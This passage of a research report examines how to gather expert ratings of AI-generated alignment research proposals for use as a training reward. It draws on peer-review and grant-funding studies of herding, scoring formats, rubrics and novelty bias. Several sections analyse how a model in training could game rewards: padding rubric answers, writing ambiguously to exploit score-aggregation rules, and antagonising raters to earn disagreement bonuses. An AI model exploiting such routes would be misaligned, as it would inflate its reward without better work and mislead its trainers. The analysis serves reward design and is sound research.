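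The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest, and women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men. Dalkey's explanation of why feedback helps only works if people who keep their original answers are more accurate. But Teplitskiy and colleagues found almost no relation between reviewers' citation counts and how far their scores were from the average of the other reviewers' scores. Although that distance is only a rough measure of quality, the finding suggests that feedback may give highly cited raters extra weight without making the ratings better.

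Reviewers also lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If the same happened with alignment proposals, showing raters each other's scores would penalise proposals that some experts love and others dislike.

Another worry is that whoever speaks first will sway the group. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, on 1,544 papers whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and the most critical one to join later. For the other half, they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale.

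The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group where favourable reviewers were supposed to go first and 25% in the other group. The difference is not statistically significant, and herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. The result is reassuring, but the reviewers had already written full reviews, which may have anchored their opinions. The first speaker could matter more in a meeting where people arrive without a written score.

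Discussion at ICML made reviewers' scores more alike but barely changed the average, which rose by 0.01 points in both groups, though some papers may have gained while others lost. Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a study of hospital care in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs. In such cases, a team that saw only the final scores would greatly overestimate its raters' reliability.

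### Collecting ratings for use as reward

Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews experiments on peer review and concludes that they show changes in behaviour more clearly than improvements in judgment. The evidence does not settle whether scores given after discussion make a better reward than independent ones, but it supports recording independent scores before any discussion and keeping both sets of scores.

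Once raters have talked, a team can no longer recover their independent scores, which it needs to estimate reliability and decide how many raters to average. The spread of independent scores may also indicate which ratings to trust. In Dalkey's experiments, when people disagreed widely on a question, the group's answer was likely to be wrong. After feedback, the same amount of disagreement went with larger errors, because the answers had converged more than they had improved.

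Raters should record their confidence at the same stage. Dalkey found that selecting the most confident people did not produce more accurate answers, but the group's average confidence in an answer was a useful guide to its accuracy. TASTE filtered its pairs by individual researchers' confidence, so a natural alternative to test is filtering by the average confidence of everyone who rated a proposal.

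The most useful contributions to the discussion are probably facts that raters can check. Dalkey found no benefit from circulating people's reasons for their estimates, but cautioned that these were only further opinions and that hard information might work better. For example, if one rater notices a test file with a telltale name, the others can confirm it and correct their scores. After the discussion, each rater should give a second score in private and note whether a new fact or a colleague's different priorities prompted any change.

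Discussion also takes expert time that could be spent on more independent ratings. In TASTE, each pair's discussion of fifteen proposals took about two hours of expert time, enough for 20 more independent ratings, which could have given every proposal a third rater. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.34, a third rater would raise the reliability of the average from 0.51 to 0.61. A team could save time by discussing only the proposals whose independent scores differ widely, plus a random sample of the rest. To find out whether the discussions helped, it could carry out some of the proposed experiments and check whether the scores from before or after discussion better predicted the results.

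## Experiments on scores, pairwise comparisons and rubrics

An expert who has read two proposals can score each one, say which is better, or mark each against a written list of criteria. A reward model learns only from what the expert records, so the format determines which parts of the expert's judgment a team can use in training.

### Raters who use different scales

Scores are quick to give and indicate roughly how good an output is, but one rater's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's leniency from their scores, taking leniency to be the gap between that rater's average and the average of all scores. In this invented example, two raters score four proposals perfectly, but the first rater happens to receive the two best.

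| Proposal | Rater | True worth | Score | Rater's average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| B | First | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| C | Second | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| D | Second | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The average of all four scores is 3, so the first rater looks lenient by 1.5 points and the second looks harsh by the same amount. After the correction, B scores one point below C, although B is worth twice as much.

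Chance differences between raters' averages even out once raters have scored enough outputs. In the three-part model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores, leniency had a variance of 0.24, while quality and opinion together had a variance of 2.55. A reviewer's average over n papers therefore has a chance variance of about 2.55 / n, which drops below 0.24 only when n reaches 11. With fewer papers, subtracting each reviewer's average would typically add more error than it removes. Comparing each rater only with others who scored the same outputs is safer, because a rater who received good proposals then doesn't look lenient.

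John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012, reported that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote this remark and point out that reviewers' scales can differ in more complicated ways than leniency. One reviewer's 0.2 might mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9, so subtracting a constant from either reviewer's scores would not make the two scales match.

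Wang and Shah asked what scores can still reveal when nobody knows anything about the raters' scales, except that each rater gives better work a higher score. In their basic case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. They proved that no fixed rule for picking the better item is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. However, a rule that involves some chance always beats it:

probability of picking the higher-scored item = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap between the scores / (1 + gap)

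Suppose two proposals are worth 3 and 2 points, and one rater scores accurately while the other adds 3 points to everything. If the lenient rater gets the better proposal, the scores are 6 and 2, and the rule picks the better proposal with 90% probability. If the lenient rater gets the worse one, the scores are 3 and 5, and the probability falls to 17%. Averaged over the two cases, the rule is right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. The rule does better because it favours the higher score more strongly when the gap is wider, and the gap tends to be wider when the lenient rater has the better proposal.

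This robustness makes the rule less accurate than picking the higher score when both raters are accurate. In Wang and Shah's simulations of that case, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, whereas picking the higher score would have made none. When one rater was biased, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. The result refutes the common belief that only the order of scores is useful when scales are unknown, but the gain is small, and Wang and Shah did not test the rule on real reviewers.

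An easier option for teams training a model is to have the same rater score all the proposals in a group, so that the rater's leniency cancels out.

### Tied scores and rankings

Raters using a short scale often give two outputs the same score. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports on 13,674 reviews from the conference now called NeurIPS. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. The organisers had told them to give a 3 or higher only to papers in the top 30%, but nearly 60% of scores were at least 3. When a reviewer scored two papers on the same feature, the scores were equal more than 30% of the time, and ties were slightly more common among the stronger papers. In training that compares outputs within a group, a rater who gives them all the same score provides no information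 about which is better.

After the reviews were in, 2,189 of the NIPS reviewers also ranked all the papers they had reviewed, with no ties allowed. Two reviewers who had read the same two papers disagreed on their order about as often in the rankings as in the scores, excluding tied scores. The rankings came late and did not affect any decisions, so some reviewers may have taken less care over them.

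Reviewers agreed especially poorly on how to order good papers. Within the top 30% by average score, two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order barely more often than chance. Selecting papers by the scores used to measure agreement makes agreement look somewhat worse than it is, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a change of format would resolve close cases.

Rankings did better than scores in a study of 3,156 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) compared reviewers' scores with the rankings they then made by adjusting the order and breaking ties. One set of reviewers assessed the applicants, and a new set then assessed the research plans of those who passed.

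| | Reliability of one score | Reliability of one ranking | Applications with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 0.54 | 0.59 | 32% |
| Research plans | 0.25 | 0.38 | 28% |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a team evaluating research plans would need nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.75 with the scores, but only five with the rankings.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. At NIPS, Shah and colleagues checked only whether two reviewers put the same papers in the same order, which differences in leniency cannot affect. The reliability figures in the Canadian study fall when reviewers use the scale differently. Tamblyn and colleagues converted each reviewer's ranking to percentiles, which removes those differences, so part of the gain may come from the conversion rather than from better judgment. Converting the original scores to percentiles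 might have achieved some of the same gain without extra work from reviewers. This conversion has the same weakness as subtracting averages, since it assumes that every reviewer received a similar mix of applications. The Canadian reviewers had about ten to thirteen each, compared with about four at NIPS.

### Pairwise comparisons

A pairwise comparison is the smallest possible ranking. To turn many comparisons into a number for each output, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a positive strength:

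probability that an expert prefers A to B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose experts prefer proposal A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons and B to C in 12 of 20. If C's strength is 1, then B's must be 1.5, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 60%, and A's must be 4.5, because 4.5 / (4.5 + 1.5) is 75%. The model then predicts that experts would prefer A to C about 82% of the time, or 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), even though nobody compared them. The logarithms of the strengths, which are 1.50 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, can serve as rewards.

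Multiplying all three strengths by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show whether the three proposals are all excellent or all useless. If a team trains only on comparisons, its model's new proposals could beat its earlier ones more and more often without the team learning whether any of them is worth carrying out.

A comparison also doesn't record how much better one output is. The model infers this from how often experts agree, but experts can all agree about a trivial difference. If two proposals are identical except for an obvious arithmetic slip in one, every expert will prefer the correct one, and the model will estimate an enormous gap. A filter like TASTE's two-point gap would be impossible with comparisons alone. The model also assumes that all outputs lie on a single scale. If most experts prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to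 A, which can happen when they value different things, no set of strengths fits those preferences.

Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, use invented data to show how scores and rankings can each supply information the other lacks. Sixteen judges score three proposals from 0 to 4, where 0 is best. Half give scores of 0, 0 and 3, and the other half give 1, 1 and 3. All sixteen rank the first proposal above the second and the second above the third. The average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so the first two proposals tie even though every judge prefers the first, while the rankings don't show that those two are nearly equal and the third is far behind. Gallo and colleagues fit a single statistical model to both kinds of data, and it places the first proposal slightly ahead of the second and the third far behind.

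A set of n outputs has n × (n − 1) / 2 possible pairs, which is 6 for a group of four but 44,850 for a batch of 300. Experts don't have to compare every pair, because the Bradley–Terry model can link outputs through shared opponents, and sorting 300 proposals takes roughly 2,500 well-chosen comparisons. At TASTE's six minutes per proposal, those comparisons would take about 500 hours if raters had to read both proposals afresh each time, while scoring each proposal once would take 30 hours. Comparisons take much less time when a rater has already read all the proposals in a small group. Long rankings are tiring, so Gallo and colleagues' reviewers scored everything and then ranked only their top six.

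Some people choose comparisons because they find it hard to use a scale evenly. *Resorting Media Ratings* describes a tool for re-sorting collections whose ratings have clumped towards the extremes. The user compares pairs of items, and the tool estimates the underlying ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for noisy answers.

### How experts write rubrics

A rubric divides a judgment into parts. Some rubrics are scales with a description for each level. For example, *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, has a ten-point scale for a paper's consistency, where a 9 or 10 means no contradictions and a 5 or 6 means some that do little harm. Other rubrics are checklists written for a single task.

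Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, wrote checklists for 101 questions put to deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each checklist, another revised it with the author until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. These "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering but were not specialists in each topic. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark essentials, and negative weights penalise errors. A response earns the full weight of a criterion it satisfies and half the weight if it satisfies it partly:

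score = sum of weights earned / sum of all positive weights

A hypothetical rubric for alignment proposals might give 5 points for a hypothesis that the experiment could refute, 4 for a suitable baseline and 3 for a cost estimate, and subtract 4 if the tested model could tell that it was being tested. A proposal that meets the first two criteria, gives a partial cost estimate and reveals the test through a file name would score (5 + 4 + 1.5 − 4) / 12, or 0.54. If the people who wrote the rubric had not thought of such clues and left out the penalty, the same proposal would score 0.88, and having more experts apply the rubric would not change that.

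A rubric can also give a good proposal a low score. Suppose the question asks for a better lie detector, and a proposal argues that the standard test data contain role-play rather than lies, then describes how to check. It might be the most useful answer in the batch, but it would earn nothing for the insight and would lose points for not building a detector. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that checklists written for single tasks may miss the overall structure of an analysis. They instead derive requirements for 99 types of financial research from 3,079 expert reports. This is a sensible way to learn what good reports usually contain, but it would not help with a good report of an unusual kind.

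The NIPS data contain signs of this problem. In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four features but ranked it lower overall. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a "fatal flaw" above one without. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the reviewers were careless or they could not express their opinions through the four features. A team using a rubric could also ask for an overall judgment and investigate when it conflicts with the rubric scores.

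*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed rubrics to grade AI agents' attempts to replicate published machine-learning papers. The team spent several weeks on the rubric for each of 20 papers, working with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that splits the goal of replicating the paper into its main contributions, then into smaller results, until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items, which an attempt either passes or fails. The score at each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it.

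This level of detail is possible because the paper's author already knows what a successful replication looks like, whereas someone writing a rubric for a new alignment question does not know the answer. Even when the answer is known, the choice of criteria matters a lot. A cheaper version of the benchmark checks only whether the code looks correct, without running it, and the scores of OpenAI's o1 on this version had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on the full version.

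### What rubrics do to agreement

Most of the evidence on rubrics is about agreement between AI judges and people, rather than among experts. Sharma and colleagues measured this agreement with F1, which is 1 when the AI judge gives the same verdicts as people. F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 when each criterion was marked as met or not met, but between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly satisfied" was also an option. Part of that drop would occur even if partial credit were no harder to judge, because a third option leaves more room for disagreement by chance.

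The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to shifts in meaning and emphasis. A team that uses a model to elaborate its rubrics to save expert time should therefore check the rewritten rubrics carefully.

Experts can agree on how work scores on each criterion and still disagree about which work is better. Two experts may both find a proposal novel but hard to carry out, yet disagree about whether to fund it. With a fixed rubric, whoever sets the weights decides for everyone how much each criterion counts, and so which work ranks higher.

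In 2013 the AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, gave reviewers a rule for turning scores on eight criteria into an overall recommendation. Its organisers wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to recommend strong acceptance for any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and had no 1s. Under this rule, a dull paper could earn a strong acceptance just by being clearly written. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

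*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proposed learning the weights from the reviewers instead. Its method takes the criterion scores and overall recommendation from every review and finds the single mapping from scores to recommendations that best fits them all. The only restriction is that better criterion scores can never lead to a worse recommendation. Each review then gets a new recommendation, the one the community as a whole would give a paper with those criterion scores.

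"Closest" can mean several things, so Noothigattu and colleagues looked for a definition with three properties. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the result should match it. If one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's throughout, its result should be too. And no reviewer should be able to pull the results towards their own opinion by misreporting it. They proved that, within a broad family of definitions, only minimising the sum of absolute differences has all three properties. When reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, the result is the median of their recommendations, so recommendations of 8, 7 and 3 give a 7.

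The method, applied to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference, chose 79% of the papers the conference had accepted. About a fifth of the programme would have changed, but nobody knows whether it would have been better.

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median ignores too much. One paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another with 8, 8, 9 and 8 both get an 8, although the second is clearly preferable. The researchers prove that any continuous rule that respects unanimity and always rewards such an improvement also gives some reviewers a reason to misreport. The original guarantees also depend on reviewers agreeing about the criterion scores. When they disagree, as real reviewers do, a reviewer can sometimes greatly change the result by very slightly misreporting a recommendation. If a team trusts its raters to report honestly,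 the ordinary average is a reasonable alternative because it separates the two papers.

A shared set of weights could address only some of the disagreement about alignment proposals. In TASTE, different expectations about what would happen caused about as many disagreements as different priorities did. Adding a rubric item on whether a technique will generalise would only record differences in expectations under a separate heading.

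### Agreement, expert time and gaming

| | Scores | Comparisons and rankings | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability for research plans in the Canadian study | 0.25 | 0.38 | Not tested |
| Expert time | About 6 minutes per proposal in TASTE | Little extra within a small group the rater has already read | About 28 hours per question to build *ResearchRubrics* |
| Likely way to game the format | Look impressive overall | Look slightly better than the alternatives | Mention everything that might be a criterion |

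Rubrics save expert time only if an AI judge can apply them. Grading one *PaperBench* attempt by hand took tens of hours, while an AI judge did it for about $66 and reached an F1 of 0.83 against human graders. Writing a new rubric for every training question would be expensive, so a team would probably need rubrics that apply to many questions.

A written rubric also gives a model a fixed target. Starace and colleagues hid the rubrics from the agents they tested, but training reveals a rubric indirectly, because the model gets more reward each time it satisfies a criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a deep research agent with rubrics that change over time. It argues that fixed rubrics written by a model can slow reward hacking (raising the reward without doing better work) but do not prevent it.

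Scoring with rubrics risks rewarding length itself. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from two of the three agents tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. This may be because longer reports contain more useful information, and Sharma and colleagues say that distinguishing this from a bias toward length would take an experiment that varies length while holding content constant. Negative criteria for padding would help, but only against the kinds of padding they list.

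No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experts to score, compare or apply a rubric to the same research proposals, whether by people or AI systems. In 2017, Shah and colleagues called for controlled experiments on rankings. The Canadian study came closest, but its reviewers always scored before they ranked, and Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that this made ranking look less beneficial than it is. A fair test would need separate experts for each format, because people who have just scored two proposals will usually rank them in the order of their scores.

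## Funding trials and publication records: how averaging treats novel and contested work

Four experts score one proposal 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4, 3 and 3. The contested proposal averages 3 and the other 3.5. A team that uses the average as reward will therefore train its model away from contested proposals, even though half of the experts gave this one the highest possible score. If each update multiplies the odds of writing an uncontested proposal by only 1.05, a model that starts by writing both kinds equally often will write contested ones less than 1% of the time after 100 updates.

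Critics of peer review have long complained that it disadvantages unusual research. Averaging keeps contested proposals away from the top of a ranking, because on a five-point scale a single 1 among four scores limits the average to 4, even if the other three experts give a 5. It does not penalise disagreement itself, since scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same average as four 3s. Novel proposals would also rank lower if experts tended to give them lower scores.

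How much a team loses depends on whether it can abandon failures early. Suppose the enthusiasts are right about half of the contested proposals and the critics are right about the other half. A team that pilots ten of them and continues only with the successes gets five projects worth 5 points each. If it had to finish all ten, they would average 3 points, and the team would do better with the uncontested proposals.

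### How grant reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who the other reviewers were. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty independently of the reviewers' opinions. A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and they calculated what share of the proposal's pairs of terms had never appeared together in the published literature.

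They estimated that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and text features such as length. The penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth. Among less novel proposals, those with slightly more novelty tended to score higher.

The size of this penalty is quite uncertain. The organisers could randomise the reviewers but not the novelty. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjusted estimate uses 689 scores, but these cover at most 72 proposals, and novelty differs only between proposals. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be less promising on average. Still, the adjusted figure is closer to training, where a single model writes several proposals on the same question, so the applicant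 and topic don't vary.

The random assignment gives firmer evidence of another effect, that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Reviewers closest to a proposal's topic scored it about a point lower than those furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice flaws other people miss. If so, averaging over a broad panel dilutes the criticism of the people who understand a proposal best.

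Reviewers may also become more conservative when they see one another's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. The first appears to be the medical-school experiment on social influence described earlier, since it had the same number of reviewers and proposals. The second had 92 reviewers and 50 microbiome proposals competing for $250,000. Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones, on scales of eight or nine points. Their comments suggest that seeing lower scores led them to look again for weaknesses in the proposal, while reviewers who saw similar or higher scores more often just said they stood by their judgment.

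Part of this asymmetry may come from the design, because reviewers who had given high scores were more likely to see lower ones and had more room to lower their own. Among reviewers who had given middling scores, and so could have been shown either higher or lower ones, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.63 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.56, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. The gap between those two changes could easily be due to chance, though other versions of the analysis found a larger one.

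The effect on an average is also modest. If two enthusiasts each lower their scores by 0.73 points and two critics each raise theirs by 0.46, the average falls by less than 0.14. Lane and colleagues calculate that 40% of the winning proposals would have changed, but that is six of fifteen, in a subset with only about two reviews per proposal. They did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were. A team that uses scores recorded before any discussion avoids the problem.

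### How journals and later readers treat novel papers

If experts undervalue novel research, its later success might reveal the mistake, but only after several years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied research articles published in 2001 in all scientific fields. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. They counted it as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field, based on how many new combinations it made and how dissimilar the combined journals were.

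The researchers' VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the study covers about a million articles. Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field. They were less likely to be in that group when citations were counted for under three years, and pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles needed at least nine years. The extra success came from readers outside the articles' own fields.

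If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, a 40% increase in odds gives a highly novel one a chance of about 1.4%, so almost all highly novel articles still fall short. The delay is a more practical problem for a team that wants to validate its ratings. If the team judges proposals by how much other researchers use the results within a year or two, experts who wrongly marked down novel proposals may appear to have been right.

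Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. However, they had data only on published articles, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them.

Submission records show a different pattern. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analysed 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. It also measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32%. Manuscripts did best when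 they combined a few unusual references with many conventional ones.

The preference for novel papers came more from the editors, who could depart from the reviewers' recommendations, than from the reviewers. Overall, reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty, although those at the physics journals somewhat favoured it. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, even when the reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. An average of the reviewers' opinions would therefore have been roughly neutral towards novelty.

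Many rejected manuscripts are missing from these records, including about half of those that *Cell* turned down, because the researchers could measure novelty only for papers they could find in print. If rejected novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere, the sample leaves out many of them and makes journals look more welcoming to novel work than they are. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a severe bias is unlikely.

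The grant and journal results can both be right, because a finished paper contains evidence that a proposal lacks. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who value surprising results still reject surprising proposals. For example, a reviewer might think one hypothesis is 80% likely and another 10% likely. An experiment that proves the unlikely one would move the reviewer's belief by 90 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other. Before the experiments, the reviewer has to multiply these figures by the chance of success, which gives 9 points for the unlikely hypothesis and 16 for the likely one. So the reviewer should prefer the unlikely idea as a paper but the likely one as a proposal.

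This suggests that people who rate alignment proposals will behave more like grant reviewers than journal reviewers. Yet the ratings of AI-written proposals described earlier show no general dislike of novelty. The researchers in TASTE tended to prefer proposals that language models scored as more novel, and in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, novelty scores were closely related to overall scores. These studies measured how novel a proposal seemed, which may have little to do with whether it combined topics in an unprecedented way. Their results make a general penalty for novelty unlikely, but raters could still penalize very strange proposals, as in the endocrine competition.

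### Novel work is not always contested

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied about as much for the most novel grant proposals as for the least novel, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journal reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. Plans to reward disagreement often assume that the work experts disagree about is the novel work, which neither study found. Boudreau and colleagues also tested a theory that allows for more disagreement about novel proposals, because reviewers are less certain about them, but the scores did not support it. They suggest that reviewers may not be able to recognise a proposal's unusual potential in advance. If so, the spread of scores will not help a team find it.

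A proposal may also be contested because it is wrong. If two experts give it a 1 because they noticed that the names of the test files reveal the test, and two give it a 5 because they missed this, the average of 3 is too high. Misreadings and gaps in knowledge also caused some of the disagreements in TASTE.

With only a few raters, the spread of scores is also very noisy. Suppose every proposal in a batch is equally controversial and scores follow a normal distribution. The variance of four scores would usually fall between 7% and 310% of its true value, so some proposals would look more contested than others purely by chance. With thirty scores, the range would narrow to between 55% and 160%.

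### Alternatives to the average

In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked scientists how they would use the spread of scores when awarding grants. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants each ranked the projects within four sets of four. For each project, they saw a real project's title, thirty invented scores, and the scores' average and standard deviation (the typical distance from the average).

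The researchers mostly followed the average, but they slightly preferred projects with more varied scores. An increase of one standard deviation in a project's average score made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, compared with 1.8 points for an increase of one standard deviation in the variance. The preference for varied scores was stronger for projects near a researcher's own field and almost disappeared for distant ones. Sets of scores with two peaks, like 5, 5, 1 and 1, had no appeal beyond their high variance. When another 250 researchers had to cut one of four projects they had chosen, they tended to drop one with more varied scores.

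Replacing the plain average with these preferences would change about 4% to 6% of funded projects. Carson and colleagues point out that a funder could get much the same effect by using variance only to break ties. Their experiment measured only the preferences of the 9% of scientists who responded, and nobody carried out the projects to see whether the contested ones produced better science.

The table compares some ways of combining four scores. Its last column shows how a model could exploit each rule by writing ambiguously, so that experts read the proposal differently. It assumes that ambiguity raises each expert's typical private error from 1 to 1.5 points without changing the proposal's worth, and it ignores the limits of the scale.

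| Reward | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 5, 2, 2, 2 | Average gain from ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Average plus half the standard deviation | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| Second-highest score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.51 |

A bonus for disagreement among raters favours contested proposals, but a model can also earn it by attaching a claim that half the field rejects to an otherwise ordinary experiment. If the reward were the mean plus one standard deviation, scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would earn about 5.7, while four 5s would earn only 5, so the model would gain by antagonising one expert. Using variance only to break ties reduces this incentive, but ties become rare once a reward model produces scores with several decimal places.

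Using the second-highest score as the reward is an example of an upper-quantile rule, which sets the reward at a point near the top of the range of scores. A high reward then requires two supporters, which protects against a single eccentric rater. Carson and colleagues offer some indirect support for such a rule, because their participants favoured projects with a few very high scores even when the average and variance were the same. But those participants also gave low scores about as much weight as high ones, whereas this rule ignores the two lowest scores. A model could therefore leave in any flaw that only half of the panel would catch, without losing reward.

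Under the highest-score rule, one strong advocate is enough for a piece of work to score well. This is the easiest rule to exploit, especially if a team trains a separate reward model for each expert, because the model in training then has to find an error in only one of them. Raters could exploit it too. Carson and colleagues mention reports of NIH reviewers who inflated scores for projects they liked and lowered those of competitors. Such a reviewer controls a quarter of the result when four scores are averaged, but could decide it alone under the highest-score rule by giving a 5.

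Some foundations have tried a more limited version called a golden ticket, which lets a reviewer guarantee funding for an application over the objections of the others. Supporters argue that negative reviews have too much influence. Carson and colleagues cite a study in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%, even when the other reviews were good. They could not test golden tickets directly, but their participants did not give negative scores extra weight. Replacing a middling score with the lowest one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the highest one helped. This finding only partly answers the argument for tickets, since one low score can keep a proposal from being funded in a tight competition even if everyone weighs it fairly.

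If tickets are scarce, experts have to save them for the proposals they care about most, which a highest-score rule doesn't require. Scarcity also limits the use of tickets as reward. Ten experts with one ticket each for a batch of 300 proposals would produce only ten positive examples, from which a reward model might learn little more than each expert's favourite topics. The model in training could then write to those topics. A team could reduce this risk by having ticket holders explain their choice and letting the other experts check the proposal for factual errors before the ticket counts.

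In a partial lottery, a funder rejects the clearly weak applications and draws winners at random from the rest. The case for it is that reviewers distinguish poorly between good proposals, as in the NIH analysis described earlier. That suggests a lottery would lose little, but it doesn't show that it would fund better research.

Rewarding acceptable proposals by lottery has the same average effect as giving them all the same reward, but it adds noise, so a team might as well use a pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, the contested proposal and the uncontested one would earn the same reward, so training would no longer favour either. But training would also stop rewarding improvements to a proposal that already passes, and the model could learn to do the minimum. If all the proposals in a group pass, a training method that compares their rewards has no differences to use.

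Lotteries are more promising for deciding which proposals to carry out. If a team runs only the experiments its experts liked, it never learns how many good ones they rejected. Running a random sample of all the proposals, including low-rated and contested ones, would show whether the average rating or another rule better predicts useful results.

### From grant applicants to a model in training

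Funders and journals judge work that people have already written, and rejected ideas often survive. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, so at least half continue in some form, perhaps with another funder. When a model is in training, usually only one panel, or one reward model that imitates it, scores its proposals, and each low score makes the model less likely to write anything similar again. A penalty too small to detect among 150 human proposals could therefore have a large effect over a training run. Grant data can't be used to estimate the size of that effect, because the applicants did not rewrite their proposals thousands of times in response to the scores.

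The link between novelty and success may not hold for AI-produced research either. A human researcher who combines two distant fields has usually studied both and has some reason to expect the combination to work. A language model can easily produce unprecedented combinations of topics. If a team rewarded its model on the novelty measure used by Boudreau and colleagues, the model could score perfectly with proposals that made no sense, and the citation record of human papers would be no evidence of those proposals' value.

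Reviewers also judge each proposal separately, so their scores don't measure variety across a large collection. If a model writes the same sound idea 500 times in different words, every copy may deserve a 4. A team would have to check for repetition directly, for example by measuring how similar the outputs are and whether the proportion of contested proposals falls during training.

Carson and colleagues say the ideal test of these rules would be a large trial that randomly assigns grant applications to different ways of combining scores and follows the results for years. They think this would probably be politically infeasible for a public funder. A company that trains models could run a smaller version much more easily. It could collect one set of independent ratings, train one copy of a model on the average rating and other copies on ratings combined in one or two other ways, and have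 AI agents carry out a random sample of each copy's proposals. Experts who did not know which copy had written a proposal could then judge whether the results were useful.

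## Surveys and published disputes: rival alignment schools and whose judgment is sampled

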